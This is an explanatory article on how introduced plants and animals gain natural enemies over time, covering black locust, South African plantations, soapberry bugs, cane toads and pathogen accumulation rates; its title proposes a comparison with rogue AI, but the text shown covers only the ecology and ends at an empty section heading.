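# How introduced species gather new enemies over time, and whether defenders would catch up with rogue AI in the same way

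## What does it mean for an introduced species to lose its enemies and gain new ones?

Black locust (*Robinia pseudoacacia*) is a North American tree, native to the Appalachian Mountains and a smaller area further west around the Ozarks. It reached Europe as an ornamental in the first half of the seventeenth century, and the earliest record from what is now the Czech Republic dates from about 1710. Foresters began planting it for timber and honey around 1750, and it now grows across most of temperate Europe. According to iDiv, the German Centre for Integrative Biodiversity Research, black locust now hosts more than 100 species of microherbivores. These are small organisms, such as leaf miners, gall midges, aphids and disease-causing fungi, that live in or on living plant tissue and feed on it.

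Europe has no native *Robinia*, as Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Host Tree and Its Specialist Insects*, so nothing there can have fed on one before the tree arrived, and each of those hundred-odd associations is at most about 400 years old. Ecologists call this gradual gain enemy accumulation. It follows a loss, because a species that people carry to a new region usually leaves most of its enemies behind. Whether and how quickly the gain makes up for the loss depends a good deal on what researchers count.

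### The basic terms

An introduced species is one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, outside its native range. It becomes an invasive species, or invader, once it has established itself, spread widely and begun to do harm. Most introduced species never do, and those that do can take a long time to be called invasive. Black locust came to Hungary in 1710 and was widespread there by 1895, but it was not officially unwelcome until 2009, according to *Cultural integration of invasive species*. It makes up a fifth of Hungarian forests, and in 2014 the tree and its honey were named "Hungarikum", something of unique value to the country.

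A natural enemy is any pathogen, parasite, parasitoid, herbivore or predator that feeds on or infects another organism. Parasitoids are insects, many of them small wasps, whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it. Some ecologists use "natural enemy" more narrowly. Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, use it only for enemies from the host's old range and call those from the new range "native enemies". The broad sense is better for studying how enemies accumulate, since an introduced species can gain them from either range.

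A specialist enemy uses only a few related host species, and a generalist uses many. The line between them is a matter of convention. *Non‐Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness With Time* (Schulte, Wahl and Staude, 2025), the study that iDiv was announcing, sorts microherbivores into four classes. Those in the narrowest class have a single host species. Those in the second have several hosts in up to four genera of one plant family, those in the third range more widely but stay within three families, and those in the fourth have hosts in more than three families.

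Residence time is the number of years since people introduced a species to a region. In practice it is a minimum, because it is counted from the first surviving record. The date of introduction can be uncertain, as it is for black locust. Many accounts say that the French royal botanist Jean Robin introduced the tree to Europe in 1601. Bouteiller, Verdu and colleagues (2019), in *A few north Appalachian populations are the source of European black locust*, think this very unlikely, because the tree is missing from the 1601 and 1620 plant lists from Robin's garden. The first mentions they know of are from England in 1634 and France in 1635, which give a residence time of about 390 years in Europe. In the Czech lands, the tree's residence time is about 315 years.

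### How a species leaves its enemies behind

An introduced species loses some of its enemies by chance, because founding groups are small and unlikely to carry all the enemies found at home. If a parasite infects one plant in fifty, a batch of ten plants picked at random has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no infected plant.

Founders also tend to come from few places. Bouteiller and colleagues compared the genes of 818 black locusts from 63 populations on both sides of the Atlantic. They traced the European trees to a limited number of Appalachian populations and found less genetic variety in Europe than in America. A narrow origin limits which enemies the founders can bring, as Colautti and colleagues explain, because each native population may have its own subset of them. It also makes the loss easy to exaggerate. Suppose a tree has 100 enemy species across its native range,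 30 of them live in the valley that supplied the founders, and 5 make the journey. The founders lost 25 enemies in the move, but a comparison with the whole native range would put the loss at 95.

Some enemies can settle only after their host has. A moth whose caterpillars eat only *Robinia* would have starved if it had landed in Europe in 1600, before the tree was there. Bringing such an enemy over after its host usually takes a second accident of transport. The host is unlikely to bring the moth with it if it travels as seed, because leaf-mining caterpillars do not live in seeds. A good deal of black locust did travel that way. The English politician William Cobbett, who boasted of selling more than a million of the trees, got the seed from around Harrisburg in Pennsylvania.

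Losing enemies counts as enemy release only if the reduced enemy pressure in the new range helps the introduced species succeed, so the lost enemies must have been holding it back. *Enemy escape* (2017), a review of the many situations in which populations escape their enemies, gives the nodding thistle as an example. When researchers removed seed-eating insects from the thistle in its native range, its population growth rose more than 2.5-fold. A plant like that has much to gain from arriving in a new range without its insects. A plant with good defences against the enemies it loses has less to gain, and Colautti and colleagues treat it as a separate case. If those defences took a lot of resources, the plant can benefit indirectly by putting the resources into growth, but that shift takes time, whereas relief from a damaging enemy is immediate.

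### From Elton to Keane and Crawley

The Swiss botanist Albert Thellung hinted at the idea in 1915, but most people associate it with the British ecologist Charles Elton, whose 1958 book on invasions started the field. According to *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release*, Elton noted that a species leaving its old enemies immediately meets possible new ones. Four years later, Gillett went further and proposed that enemies will eventually evolve to exploit any species that becomes very abundant.

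The usual reference for the enemy release hypothesis is a 2002 paper on plants by Keane and Crawley. According to *Enemy escape*, the hypothesis assumes that specialist enemies from the old range usually don't come along, that specialists already in the new range rarely move onto the newcomer or do so slowly, and that generalists there attack it but fail to control its numbers. All of these assumptions could be true in the first decade after an introduction and false in the third century, so the hypothesis is compatible with enemies accumulating later.

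An earlier definition referred to the "absence" of enemies, which is rarely literally true. Heger, Jeschke and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Description*, have since changed the wording to "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success."

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

By "enemy pressure" Heger and Jeschke mean a compound of how many enemy species there are, how many individuals, and how much each one harms the host. That is a sensible thing to want to know, but hardly anyone measures all of it at once. Most studies report one of the following:

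- Enemy richness: the number of enemy species on record for a host.
- Damage: the tissue, growth, survival or seed that individual hosts lose to enemies.
- Population effect: the change in the host's numbers or growth rate that its enemies cause.
- Spillover: harm to native species from enemies that have multiplied on an invader.

Richness, the number of enemy species, is by far the easiest measure to get, because for centuries naturalists have recorded which insects they found on which plants. But it need not track damage. Suppose a shrub is introduced in 1800 and has two enemies by 1850 and twelve by 1950. The twelve may not do more damage than the two did.

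| | Leaf area lost in 1850 | Leaf area lost in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| A moth caterpillar | 6% | 3% |
| A leaf fungus | 2% | 1% |
| Ten later arrivals, together | none | 4% |
| Total damage | 8% | 8% |
| Enemy richness | 2 species | 12 species |

The ten later arrivals use the same young leaves as the first two and leave less for them, so the shrub is no worse off even though richness has gone up sixfold. If a blight then arrives in 1960 and destroys another 40 per cent of the leaf area, richness rises only from 12 to 13, but damage jumps to nearly half the foliage.

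Enemies can also damage a species without reducing its population. If the shrub drops 10,000 seeds on ground with room for 50 seedlings, an insect that eats half the seeds may leave the next generation just as large. Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, argue that some fast-growing invasive plants stay dominant under heavy enemy loads because they regrow quickly, and that the enemies they feed can then spread to slower-growing native plants.

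Black locust is a case in which the number of enemy species does not match the harm they do. Mally, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Non-native plant drives the spatial dynamics of its herbivores*, report that Europe's native generalist herbivores had only a marginal impact on the tree. Five North American specialists that were accidentally introduced after it have had a considerably higher impact. A sawfly appeared in 1825, a leaf-mining moth in 1970, an aphid in 1978, a second leaf-mining moth in 1983 and a gall midge in 2003. A total of "more than 100 species" does not show this difference. The database that Schulte and colleagues used does not separate native microherbivores from introduced ones, and they say that their result "speaks to richness only".

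There is some evidence that individual trees now suffer. Wilkaniec, Borowiak-Sobkowiak and colleagues (2021), in *Biotic and abiotic factors causing the collapse of Robinia pseudoacacia L*, examined 60 old black locusts in three Polish cities, where people had long thought the species was nearly free of pests. Five of the seven insects in their analysis were the same North American specialists. But the insects can explain only part of the trees' poor health. Street trees averaged 75.5 points out of 100 for health, against 85.7 for park trees, and they also faced road salt, paving and toxic metals. A survey of sick trees also can't show whether Europe has fewer black locusts than it would have had without the insects.

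### Comparing old arrivals with recent ones

To learn how introduced species gather enemies over time, researchers usually compare many species that arrived at different dates, much as one can learn how children grow by measuring a whole school on one afternoon. Ideally, they would follow each species from its arrival and count its enemies every few years, but for black locust that study would have had to begin in the 1630s.

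Schulte and colleagues did this for Europe. They started from 127,032 known pairings of a plant with a microherbivore and looked up the earliest European record of each introduced plant. They found usable dates, all after 1492, for 998 species, of which 942 also had all the other data they needed. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the logarithm of the number of microherbivores on a plant from its date of introduction, the size of its European range, the distance to its native range, its relatedness to native plants and whether it is woody. The slope on the date can be read as the gain per century.

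That reading assumes that a plant introduced in 1700 had gathered about as many enemies by 1750 as a plant introduced in 1975 has today. This is doubtful, partly because people moved different plants in 1700 than in 1975, and for different purposes. Plants that arrived early have also had longer to spread, and a widespread plant meets more insects. Including range size in the model corrects for the difference in spread, but it probably also removes some of the real effect of time, because plants meet more insects over time partly by spreading.

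Uneven study effort worries me less than the others only in one respect, which is that its direction is known.

Recent arrivals have been studied less, so they seem to have fewer enemies than they do, and the gain over time looks steeper than it is. Colautti and colleagues cite a sample of 26 studies on the parasites of rats, rabbits and mosquitofish, which have invaded much of the world. Only five of the studies dealt with parasites in the introduced range. Schulte and colleagues reran part of their analysis on the German flora alone, which botanists have studied more thoroughly and evenly. The effect of range size held up there, but that doesn't settle how much uneven study exaggerates the gain over time.

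Old plant collections can avoid some of these problems. *Testing enemy release of non-native plants across time and space* (2022) used historical herbarium specimens of 10 non-native species in Norway. Pressed leaves keep their holes and blotches, so specimens from different decades can show how damage to the same species has changed. But collectors may have preferred undamaged plants.

### Three possible time courses

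There are two common baselines for judging whether an introduced species has caught up in enemies: the same species in its native range, and the native species that live beside it in the new range. An introduced species can have as many enemies as its new neighbours while still having far fewer than its own species has at home.

By either comparison, the gap could close within a few decades. Dickie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hawkes suggesting that enemy release may last as little as 50 years. If that is typical, many invaders that ecologists study today have already lost the advantage.

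The gap could also close slowly, over centuries. The comparison by Schulte and colleagues suggests that introduced plants reach the enemy richness of the average native after roughly 180 years if they are woody and 306 years if they are not.

*Enemy escape* calls an escape "transient" if the enemies eventually catch up and "definitive" if they never do. It classes invasions as definitive, but acknowledges that Gillett's argument implies they are transient given enough time. It also notes that researchers rarely consider how long an escape lasts. Black locust would have looked like a definitive case for a long time, because the first known specialist from its native range appeared about 190 years after the earliest European mention of the tree, and the second appeared another 145 years later.

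## How do native enemies come to attack a newcomer?

The specialists that attacked black locust in its native range were slow to follow it to Europe. Native generalists could attack it right away, because an insect that already eats the leaves of many trees can try a new one. Enemies reach an introduced species by several routes, and the speed of each depends on how well equipped the enemy already is to attack the species when they meet.

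Whichever route it takes, a native enemy must encounter the newcomer, recognise it as food, be able to feed on it, and reproduce on it. The last condition is the strictest. An insect population can survive on an introduced plant alone only if each female leaves, on average, at least one daughter that breeds on the same plant. If the average is 0.4, a hundred founding females become 40 in the next generation, then 16, then about six, and soon none. The insects may still appear on the plant every summer if a native host nearby keeps supplying more, and a naturalist would be right to list the species as an enemy.

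### Generalists that feed at once

A generalist needs little more than contact with a newcomer to start attacking it. *Should I Eat or Should I Go?*, a review of short-horned grasshoppers and their new host plants, found that in most studies the grasshoppers preferred introduced plants. This may be partly because fast-growing invaders are easy food. Dickie and colleagues suggest that such plants may put few resources into the standing defences that keep generalists off.

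However, fewer than 10 per cent of plant-eating insects are generalists, according to the grasshopper review. *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions* (Bertelsmeier, Bonnamour and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason introduced plants start out with few native insects. Even a grasshopper that prefers an introduced leaf in a feeding trial may not be able to raise young on it. In a meta-analysis that the grasshopper review cites, only 17 per cent of 87 studies found that plant-eaters became more abundant or diverse after a plant invasion.

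Crous, Burgess and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological disequilibrium drives insect pest and pathogen accumulation in non-native trees*, used decades of plantation inventories to identify the insects and diseases that attack introduced pines, eucalypts and Australian acacias grown for timber in South Africa. Pines are conifers and eucalypts are flowering plants, so they are very distantly related, yet they shared half of their native insect pests. Almost a quarter of the native pests fed on all three kinds of tree. These insects seem to be generalists that feed on whatever is abundant.

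Native enemies also do less damage than the specialists that have arrived from abroad. Some, such as scarab beetle larvae and locusts, attack the roots and soft bark of newly planted saplings but do not feed on grown trees. They become serious pests only where people plant saplings in ground that already holds many of these insects.

### Shifts from a related native host

More specialised enemies can sometimes add a newcomer to their diet if it resembles a host they already use. Ecologists call the move onto a new host species a host shift. Related plants tend to share the scents that insects use to find them and the chemical defences that attackers must overcome, so an enemy of one plant has a fair chance of recognising a related one and surviving on it. In South Africa, the native fungus *Chrysoporthe austroafricana* lives on a native tree in the myrtle family. It now also causes a serious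 stem canker in planted eucalypts, which belong to the same family.

The three plantation trees differ in how many native relatives they have, so comparing them is a rough test of whether relatedness matters more than time or planted area. The figures below come from Crous and colleagues.

| | Pines | Eucalypts | Acacias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale planting began | 1825 | 1828 | 1864 |
| Share of plantation area | 51% | 41% | 8% |
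| Native tree species in the same family | none | 25 | about 80 |
| Native insect pests | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Pathogens from outside South Africa | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| All insect pests and pathogens | 28 | 45 | 25 |

Only one native pathogen attacks the pines, a root-rot fungus called *Armillaria fuscipes* that infects all three kinds of tree and many others. If time or area determined how many enemies a tree gathers, the pines should have the most. Crous and colleagues conclude that the lack of native relatives has protected the pines from native diseases.

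That conclusion is based on small numbers. Subtracting the other categories from the total for acacias leaves two native pathogens, one of which is presumably the same *Armillaria*. If so, the contrast between acacias and pines depends on a single fungus.

A comparison with Spain is more persuasive. Monterey pine (*Pinus radiata*) had grown near a native pine in north-west Spain for less than 70 years and had already picked up two native pathogens that specialise on pines. Pines in South Africa have picked up no such pathogens in roughly 300 years.

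Relatedness did not predict which native insects fed on the plantation trees. That seems to conflict with Bertelsmeier and colleagues, who report that introduced plants escape more insects where no close relatives grow. The two findings may be compatible, because a list of plantation pests consists largely of generalists, whose choice of host depends little on plant family. The insects that a newcomer without relatives fails to attract are mostly specialists, which don't appear on such a list.

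An introduced plant with a wider range has more encounters with native enemies. Dense stands help an enemy spread after its first successful attack, because a spore or weak-flying insect that leaves one plant is likely to land on another of the same kind. If a disease infects a lone garden tree, it may die out with that tree.

A newcomer's relatedness to an enemy's usual host affects both whether the enemy recognises it and whether the enemy's young survive on it, and the two effects multiply. A made-up example compares this with the effect of more contact. Suppose that 10,000 females of a native moth pass close to an introduced shrub each year. If the shrub is unlike their usual host, perhaps 1 in 100 lays eggs on it, and 1 in 50 of those broods produces any adults, which makes two successful broods a year. If the shrub spreads until it meets 50 times as many moths, the figure rises to 100.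 But if the shrub is a close relative of the usual host, half the females might lay on it and 40 per cent of their broods might succeed, which gives 2,000 successful broods a year without any spread.

Bufford and colleagues reached a similar ranking in 2016 from records of real plants and pathogens. They found that taxonomic similarity explained new associations between native and introduced species better than opportunity for contact did. The South African figures also only partly support contact as an explanation. The number of insect pests from abroad rose roughly in line with planted area, but the numbers of native insects and of pathogens did not.

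### Old enemies that catch up

An enemy from the host's original range already recognises the host, eats it and breeds on it. It only has to reach the new range, which can take five years or two centuries depending on trade and luck. Dickie and colleagues expect this route to be most common for plants that come from nearby or well-connected places and for plants that people ship often.

The Chinese tallow tree (*Triadica sebifera*) is a recent example. This Asian tree invades coastal wetlands and forests in the south-eastern United States, where it has few specialist insects. Researchers have been testing candidate insects for deliberate release since 2006. Meanwhile, a leaf-feeding moth, *Caloptilia triadicae*, established itself without anyone releasing it. Wheeler, Hight and Wright (2017) studied its effect on the tree in *Impact of Field Densities of the Naturalized Defoliator Caloptilia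 triadicae*.

An enemy that arrives may still fail to establish. The climate may be wrong, the founders may be too few to find mates, or the nearest host may be too far away. Deliberate releases give some idea of how often enemies establish in favourable conditions, because biologists choose suitable species and put them directly on the target. According to Crous and colleagues, South Africa has released 106 insects and pathogens against invasive plants, and 75 of them have established. Enemies that arrive by accident presumably establish much less often.

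The specialists that arrive tend to stay with their old host. None of the foreign insect pests in the South African inventories fed on more than one of the three plantation genera. These insects can be devastating, partly because a large plantation supplies so much food and partly because they may have left their own enemies behind.

An introduced plant can grow in a new country for a long time before insects accidentally brought from its home range become pests. Large-scale acacia planting in South Africa began in 1864, and by 2016 the inventories listed no accidentally introduced Australian insect as a pest of acacia plantations. A few Australian sap-feeders had reached wild acacias outside the plantations, apparently without much effect.

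An introduced species can also change when an enemy from its native range arrives later. *Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants* discusses old pressed specimens of wild parsnip, which show that the plant's chemical defences fell after its introduction and rose again once a specialist webworm arrived.

### Enemies that learn or evolve

A native enemy that cannot use the newcomer well may still improve. In *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, Sheppard, Brian and colleagues (2026) describe a likely order in which individual natives first adjust within their own lifetimes and genetic change follows over generations. The adjustment within a lifetime, called plasticity, includes learning and changes in growth. Behaviour may often have to change before anatomy can, because a bug that never visits an introduced plant gains nothing from mouthparts that fit its fruit.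 *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* points out that soapberry bugs in Australia, for example, probably began to use an introduced vine before their mouthparts changed.

Evolution also needs heritable variation, which may be absent. Biologists offered new plants to specialist leaf beetles and found no evidence of genetic variation in feeding in about half of the pairings. Where they did find such variation, the plant was usually a close relative of the beetle's normal host.

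The best-documented case of a native enemy successfully attacking a newcomer is the North American soapberry bug (*Jadera haematoloma*), an insect that pushes its beak through the wall of a fruit to feed on the seeds inside. In southern Florida its native host is balloon vine, whose seeds sit in the middle of an inflated capsule. From about 1955, people in central and northern Florida planted large numbers of a south-east Asian goldenrain tree (*Koelreuteria elegans*) from the same plant family. Its fruits are much flatter, so a bug with a short beak can reach the seeds.

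In *Genetic architecture of adaptive differentiation in evolving host races*, Carroll, Dingle and colleagues (2001) compared bugs from balloon vine and goldenrain tree. The beak is almost 70 per cent as long as the body in bugs from balloon vine, but little more than 50 per cent in those from goldenrain tree. Museum specimens from before the change look like the bugs that still live on balloon vine, which is good evidence that the short beak is the new form.

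To test whether diet caused the difference, the researchers reared both kinds of bug on both kinds of seed, and the two groups still differed. They then crossed the groups and measured the offspring over two generations. Additive genetic effects, the kind that parents pass on most predictably, accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in beak length.

The change took about 100 generations, since the bugs fit in two or three generations a year on the new host. Plant and animal breeders have a simple rule for how fast a trait should change under selection:

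R = h² × S

In the equation R = h²S, R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit additively, and S is the difference between the average of the individuals that breed and the average of the whole population. Beak length as a percentage of body length fell by 20 points over 100 generations, so R was 0.2 points. With h² at 0.6, S was about 0.33 points. In a bug 12 millimetres long, the successful parents needed beaks only about 0.04 millimetres shorter than average. Evolution was probably not so steady, but if the whole change happened in the first 20 generations, S would be five times as large, about 0.2 millimetres, which is still small.

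The bugs changed in other ways too. Goldenrain seeds contain about 50 per cent more fat and 50 per cent less protein than balloon vine seeds, and they come in one large crop each year rather than a few at a time. Bugs from goldenrain tree lay about twice as many eggs as bugs from balloon vine, and the eggs are 20 per cent smaller. The rate of development has also changed quickly, but the two races take similar times to mature in the wild, so the difference appears only when they are reared on the same seeds.

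Adapting to the new host has made the bugs worse at using the old one. Bugs of the new race mature 25 per cent faster on goldenrain seeds than on balloon vine seeds, survive 20 per cent more often and lay almost twice as many eggs. The two races can still interbreed, but they mostly live hundreds of kilometres apart and many adults cannot fly, which has probably helped the new race keep its adaptations. The process has not started in the Bahamas, where soapberry bugs live among goldenrain trees but ignore the fruit.

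Australia provides a test in the opposite direction. The local soapberry bug, *Leptocoris tagalicus*, feeds on native trees with fairly small fruits and has moved onto balloon vines from tropical America, most of which have much larger fruits. *And the Beak Shall Inherit* (2005), by Carroll and several of the same colleagues, compared museum specimens with living bugs. Beaks had lengthened by roughly 5 to 10 per cent within about 40 years, and the longer-beaked bugs attacked the vine's seeds nearly twice as effectively. *Reticulate macro- and microevolution in an Australian soapberry bug* describes later work on four introduced vines. The bugs have longer beaks on the three with large fruits and shorter beaks on the fourth, whose fruits do not inflate. It is hard to explain all of these cases without selection by fruit size.

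The genetic basis of the longest Australian beaks came from crosses between two shorter-beaked races on native hosts. The native community happened to hold the necessary variation, but it was split between two populations that had to interbreed first.

In *Natural selection and maladaptive plasticity counteract each other*, Cenzer (2016) found that the North American bug's immediate, plastic response to its host plant works against what selection favours, a handicap the bugs had to overcome. So the usual sequence, in which plasticity prepares the way for evolution, does not always hold.

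Chinese tallow tree is a less certain case. Siemann, Rogers and DeWalt argued in 2006 that American insects had adapted to it rapidly. Cameron and Spencer (2010), in *Entomofauna of the Introduced Chinese Tallow Tree*, compared insect samples taken from tallow stands on the Texas coast in 1982 and 2004 and found that the insects had become more like those of native woodland. But this change could simply mean that more woodland insects had come across the tree, without any of them evolving. Siemann, DeWalt and colleagues (2016), in *An experimental test of the EICA hypothesis in multiple ranges*, grew 1,000 tallow trees in seven gardens over three growing seasons and found that insect damage was low in Texas, where the tree remains invasive.

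The snail kite shows how easily plasticity can be mistaken for evolution. This endangered bird of prey eats almost nothing but apple snails, which it pulls from their shells with its slender, hooked bill. In the early 2000s, a much larger apple snail from South America invaded its Florida wetlands. In *Rapid morphological change of a top predator with the invasion of a novel prey* (2018), Cattau and colleagues reported that the kites' bills and bodies had grown substantially in less than a decade. Larger young were more likely to survive, and family records showed that bill size is partly heritable, so larger bills could have evolved by natural selection. But when the researchers used those records to estimate each bird's genetic tendency towards a large bill, they found that plasticity explained most of the change. Whatever the exact cause, the kites became able to handle the new snail much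 sooner than evolution alone would have allowed.

Published studies probably over-represent cases where native enemies did attack a newcomer. Carroll (2007), in *Natives adapting to invasive species*, notes that the most widely reported cases of natives evolving in response to invaders are plant-eating insects that have shifted onto introduced plants. Biologists have little reason to write about an insect that continues to ignore an introduced tree, and the soapberry bugs of the Bahamas have been written about mainly because their Florida relatives are well known.

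### Adaptation that does not lead to control

A native species can adapt to an invader by no longer attacking it. Cane toads, which people brought to Australia in 1935, carry heart poisons that no native Australian frog or toad has. A red-bellied black snake that eats a large cane toad will probably die.

For *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) collected 12 black snakes from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and 12 from places without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its main poison glands removed. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the 12 from places without toads also ate the toad, but none of the 12 from places with toads did.

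To test resistance, the researchers gave 41 snakes a small dose of toad poison and measured how much it slowed their swimming. The 13 snakes from areas with toads slowed down less than the other 28, and resistance was higher where toads had been present longer.

Learning did not seem to explain either result. The team fed 16 inexperienced snakes a mouse or lizard laced with enough poison to make the snakes ill, and they kept accepting the same prey afterwards. In other trials, four small doses over several weeks did not build up resistance. A black snake generation takes about three years, so the differences must have arisen in fewer than 23 generations.

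The snakes in the feeding test came from only two localities of each type, at least 410 kilometres apart, so some other regional difference might have affected the results. A laced mouse is also a poor imitation of a toad, and snakes might learn from a real one. Even so, the rise in resistance with years of exposure is hard to explain without selection.

Evolution favoured the snakes that left toads alone, and the added resistance only lessens the harm when a snake occasionally eats one by mistake. According to *Choose your meals carefully*, black snakes have also become less able to swallow a toad large enough to kill them. These changes help the snakes live beside the toad, but they leave it with one fewer predator and put no pressure on its numbers.

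Some predators have not managed even that. In *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021) counted two species of large monitor lizard at 45 sites across the toad's range. One species collapsed when toads arrived and showed no sign of recovery at most sites, including some that toads had occupied for up to 80 years. The other was largely unaffected. The keelback, a snake that eats frogs, tolerates toad poison fairly well and remains common where toads live. In *Adaptation or preadaptation*, Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues asked whether it evolved that tolerance after 1935 or already had it. If the tolerance is older than the toads' arrival, the keelback, like the fungus on the eucalypts, already had what it needed to attack the newcomer.

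Edith's checkerspot butterfly adapted well to an introduced plant, and its success made it vulnerable. Singer and Parmesan followed one isolated population in a Nevada meadow for decades (*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, 2018). The caterpillars traditionally ate a small native annual, blue-eyed Mary. Cattle ranching brought in ribwort plantain from Europe, and caterpillars survived better on it from the start, although they grew more slowly. Females that preferred to lay their eggs on plantain left more offspring, so the preference spread over the following decades until the butterflies had abandoned the native plant altogether.

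In 2005 the ranchers took their cattle away. Grass grew around the plantain and shaded it, and the caterpillars, which need warmth, died out. The native plant, blue-eyed Mary, grew on drier ground that the grass did not cover, so butterflies that still used it would probably have survived. The researchers saw no butterflies in the meadow from 2008 to 2012, though the plantain was still growing there. When butterflies from elsewhere recolonised the site in 2013 and 2014, they laid their eggs only on blue-eyed Mary.

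## How fast do introduced plants gather pathogens and plant-eating insects?

The soapberry bug took about 100 generations to adapt to goldenrain tree. We can't infer much from this about how fast a plant gathers enemies overall, because the bug is one enemy among many and most of the others arrive by different routes. Researchers have estimated the overall rate by comparing large numbers of plants introduced at different times. Their estimates of how long a plant needs to catch up range from less than two centuries to about a thousand years.

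### European plants in the United States

Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010) made the most thorough estimate for pathogens, in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*. They took a random sample of 473 flowering plants that are native to Europe and now grow wild in the United States, and kept the 124 for which they found all the data they needed. For each plant, they counted the viruses and the rust, smut and powdery mildew fungi reported on it in Europe and in the United States. These fungi infect leaves, stems and flowers, and most can grow only on living plants.

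The more a plant is studied, the longer its list of known pathogens will be. To correct for this, Mitchell and colleagues counted the publications on each plant in each range and included the logarithm of that count in every model. They measured residence time up to 2003, and the longest was 403 years. They measured range size as the total area of the states where a plant grows, which is coarse because a plant found only in one corner of Texas is counted as occupying the whole state.

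Plants that had been in North America for 400 years had about six times as many pathogen species as plants that had been there for 40. The most widespread plants had 21 times as many pathogen species as the least widespread. Plants with a history of farm use had over five times as many as plants without one.

These three effects were largely independent. Residence time and range size were almost uncorrelated in this sample (r = 0.003), so wider spread does not explain why older arrivals had more pathogens. The sixfold difference is an average. Recent arrivals all had few pathogens, but some old ones had many and others still had few.

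The plants' traits mattered much less in the new range than in the native one. In Europe, where the plants are native, those adapted to richer conditions had 57 per cent more pathogens than stress-tolerant ones. In the United States, stress tolerance, height and leaf thickness explained little of the variation in pathogen numbers. Mitchell and colleagues think this is because a trait can affect infection only after a pathogen reaches the plant, and many pathogens have not yet reached these plants in America. More time, a larger area and farming all increase the number of encounters between plants and pathogens.

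An earlier analysis, *The fate of introduced plants* (Mitchell and Pulley, 2008), separated pathogens by origin for 226 plants from Europe and the Mediterranean that now grow wild in North America. Pathogens from the plants' old range increased strongly with both residence time and range size. Pathogens already resident in North America increased strongly with range size but only weakly with residence time. One would expect this if resident pathogens only have to meet the plant, while those from the old range must first cross an ocean.

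### How long until a plant has as many pathogens as at home?

The plants that had been in the United States longest still had 60 per cent fewer reported pathogens there than in Europe, where they had been gathering pathogens for at least 8,000 years. Mitchell and colleagues found no sign that the increase was levelling off among the oldest arrivals.

How long introduced plants take to gather as many pathogens as they have at home depends on the shape of the accumulation curve. As a rough illustration, suppose a plant has one pathogen after 40 years and six after 400. If six is 60 per cent below the number at home, the plant has 15 there. The starting value of one is arbitrary, but it does not affect when the plant catches up.

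If richness grows by a constant percentage, a sixfold increase in 360 years means that it doubles every

360 × ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 139 years.

Going from six pathogens to 15 takes about 1.3 doublings, or roughly another 180 years if the doubling time stays constant. If the plant instead gains pathogens at a constant rate, five in 360 years is one every 72 years, so the remaining nine take about 650 years. If growth gradually slows, so that every tenfold increase in residence time multiplies the number of pathogens by six, the plant needs about 900 more years.

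| How richness grows | Pathogens after 200 years | Further years to reach the home level | Total years since introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a constant percentage | 2.2 | about 180 | about 580 |
| By a constant number | 3.2 | about 650 | about 1,050 |
| Ever more slowly | 3.5 | about 900 | about 1,300 |

All three curves pass through the same two points, and even halfway between them they differ by little more than one pathogen. Pathogen counts on real plants vary far more than that, so it is hard to distinguish the curves using existing data, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of five.

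Mitchell and colleagues' model assumes that the number of pathogen species on a plant grows by a constant percentage. They tested for levelling off by letting the curve bend away from that shape. This did not improve the fit, but with 124 plants the test could easily have missed a slight bend. Partly from studies of other hosts, they guess that the number may stop growing after roughly a thousand years. That pattern is closer to adding a constant number of species than to the curve in their model.

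The size of the remaining gap is uncertain too. In a separate model, Mitchell and colleagues estimated the share of its home pathogens that each plant had escaped. The share for the oldest arrivals was about a third of the share for the newest. No plant can escape more than 100 per cent of its pathogens, so the gap for the oldest would be at most about 33 per cent, instead of 60. The model adjusts for range size, farm use and study effort, which may explain the difference. With a gap of 33 per cent, the plants would catch up in about 80 years under constant-percentage growth and about 220 years under constant-number growth.

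### Catching up with the neighbours in Europe

Schulte and colleagues used the easier baseline, the average native plant in the new range. They estimate that introduced woody plants take about 180 years to reach it and non-woody ones take 306.

The plants in this study gained enemies more slowly than those in the American study. Each additional century of residence was associated with 38 per cent more microherbivore species on woody plants and 25 per cent more on non-woody ones. At those rates, the number of species doubles in about 215 years on woody plants and 310 years on non-woody ones, compared with 139 years for pathogens in the American study.

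The European plants catch up sooner because they start so close to the native average. The fitted lines imply that a woody plant introduced today would already have about 3.4 microherbivore species, compared with a native average of about 6.1, and a non-woody plant would have about 2.1, compared with 4.1. A newcomer therefore starts with at least half the native number.

Plants probably start lower than that. The database lists only recorded pairings, so it omits plants with no known microherbivores. Recent arrivals are the most likely to have none, so leaving such plants out raises the starting point and flattens the slope.

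The plants with known introduction dates also seem to be unusual. Introduced woody plants in the whole database averaged 2.2 microherbivores, but those in the analysis of introduction dates averaged about five. Botanists presumably dated and mapped the best-known plants first, so the estimate of 180 years may be about right for a common park tree but much too short for an obscure shrub.

Range size again predicted richness better than time did. It accounted for 11 per cent of the variation that no other factor could explain, more than three times the share for introduction date. Woody plants with ten times the range had twice as many microherbivores, and non-woody plants had 1.65 times as many. Dividing the slope for range by the slope for time shows that, for both kinds of plant, a tenfold larger range was associated with the same increase in richness as about 220 more years of residence.

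Woody plants matched the average native once they occupied about 270,000 square kilometres. Non-woody plants needed about 1.1 million, which is close to the average range of a native European plant.

Widespread introduced plants that had gathered as many enemies as native plants still had a different mix of them. Each microherbivore on these introduced plants fed on about 30 plant species on average, compared with 15 for those on native non-woody plants and 12 for those on native woody plants. Canadian goldenrod, for example, hosts a native powdery mildew that infects a broad range of plants, according to iDiv.

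### The argument over rapid saturation

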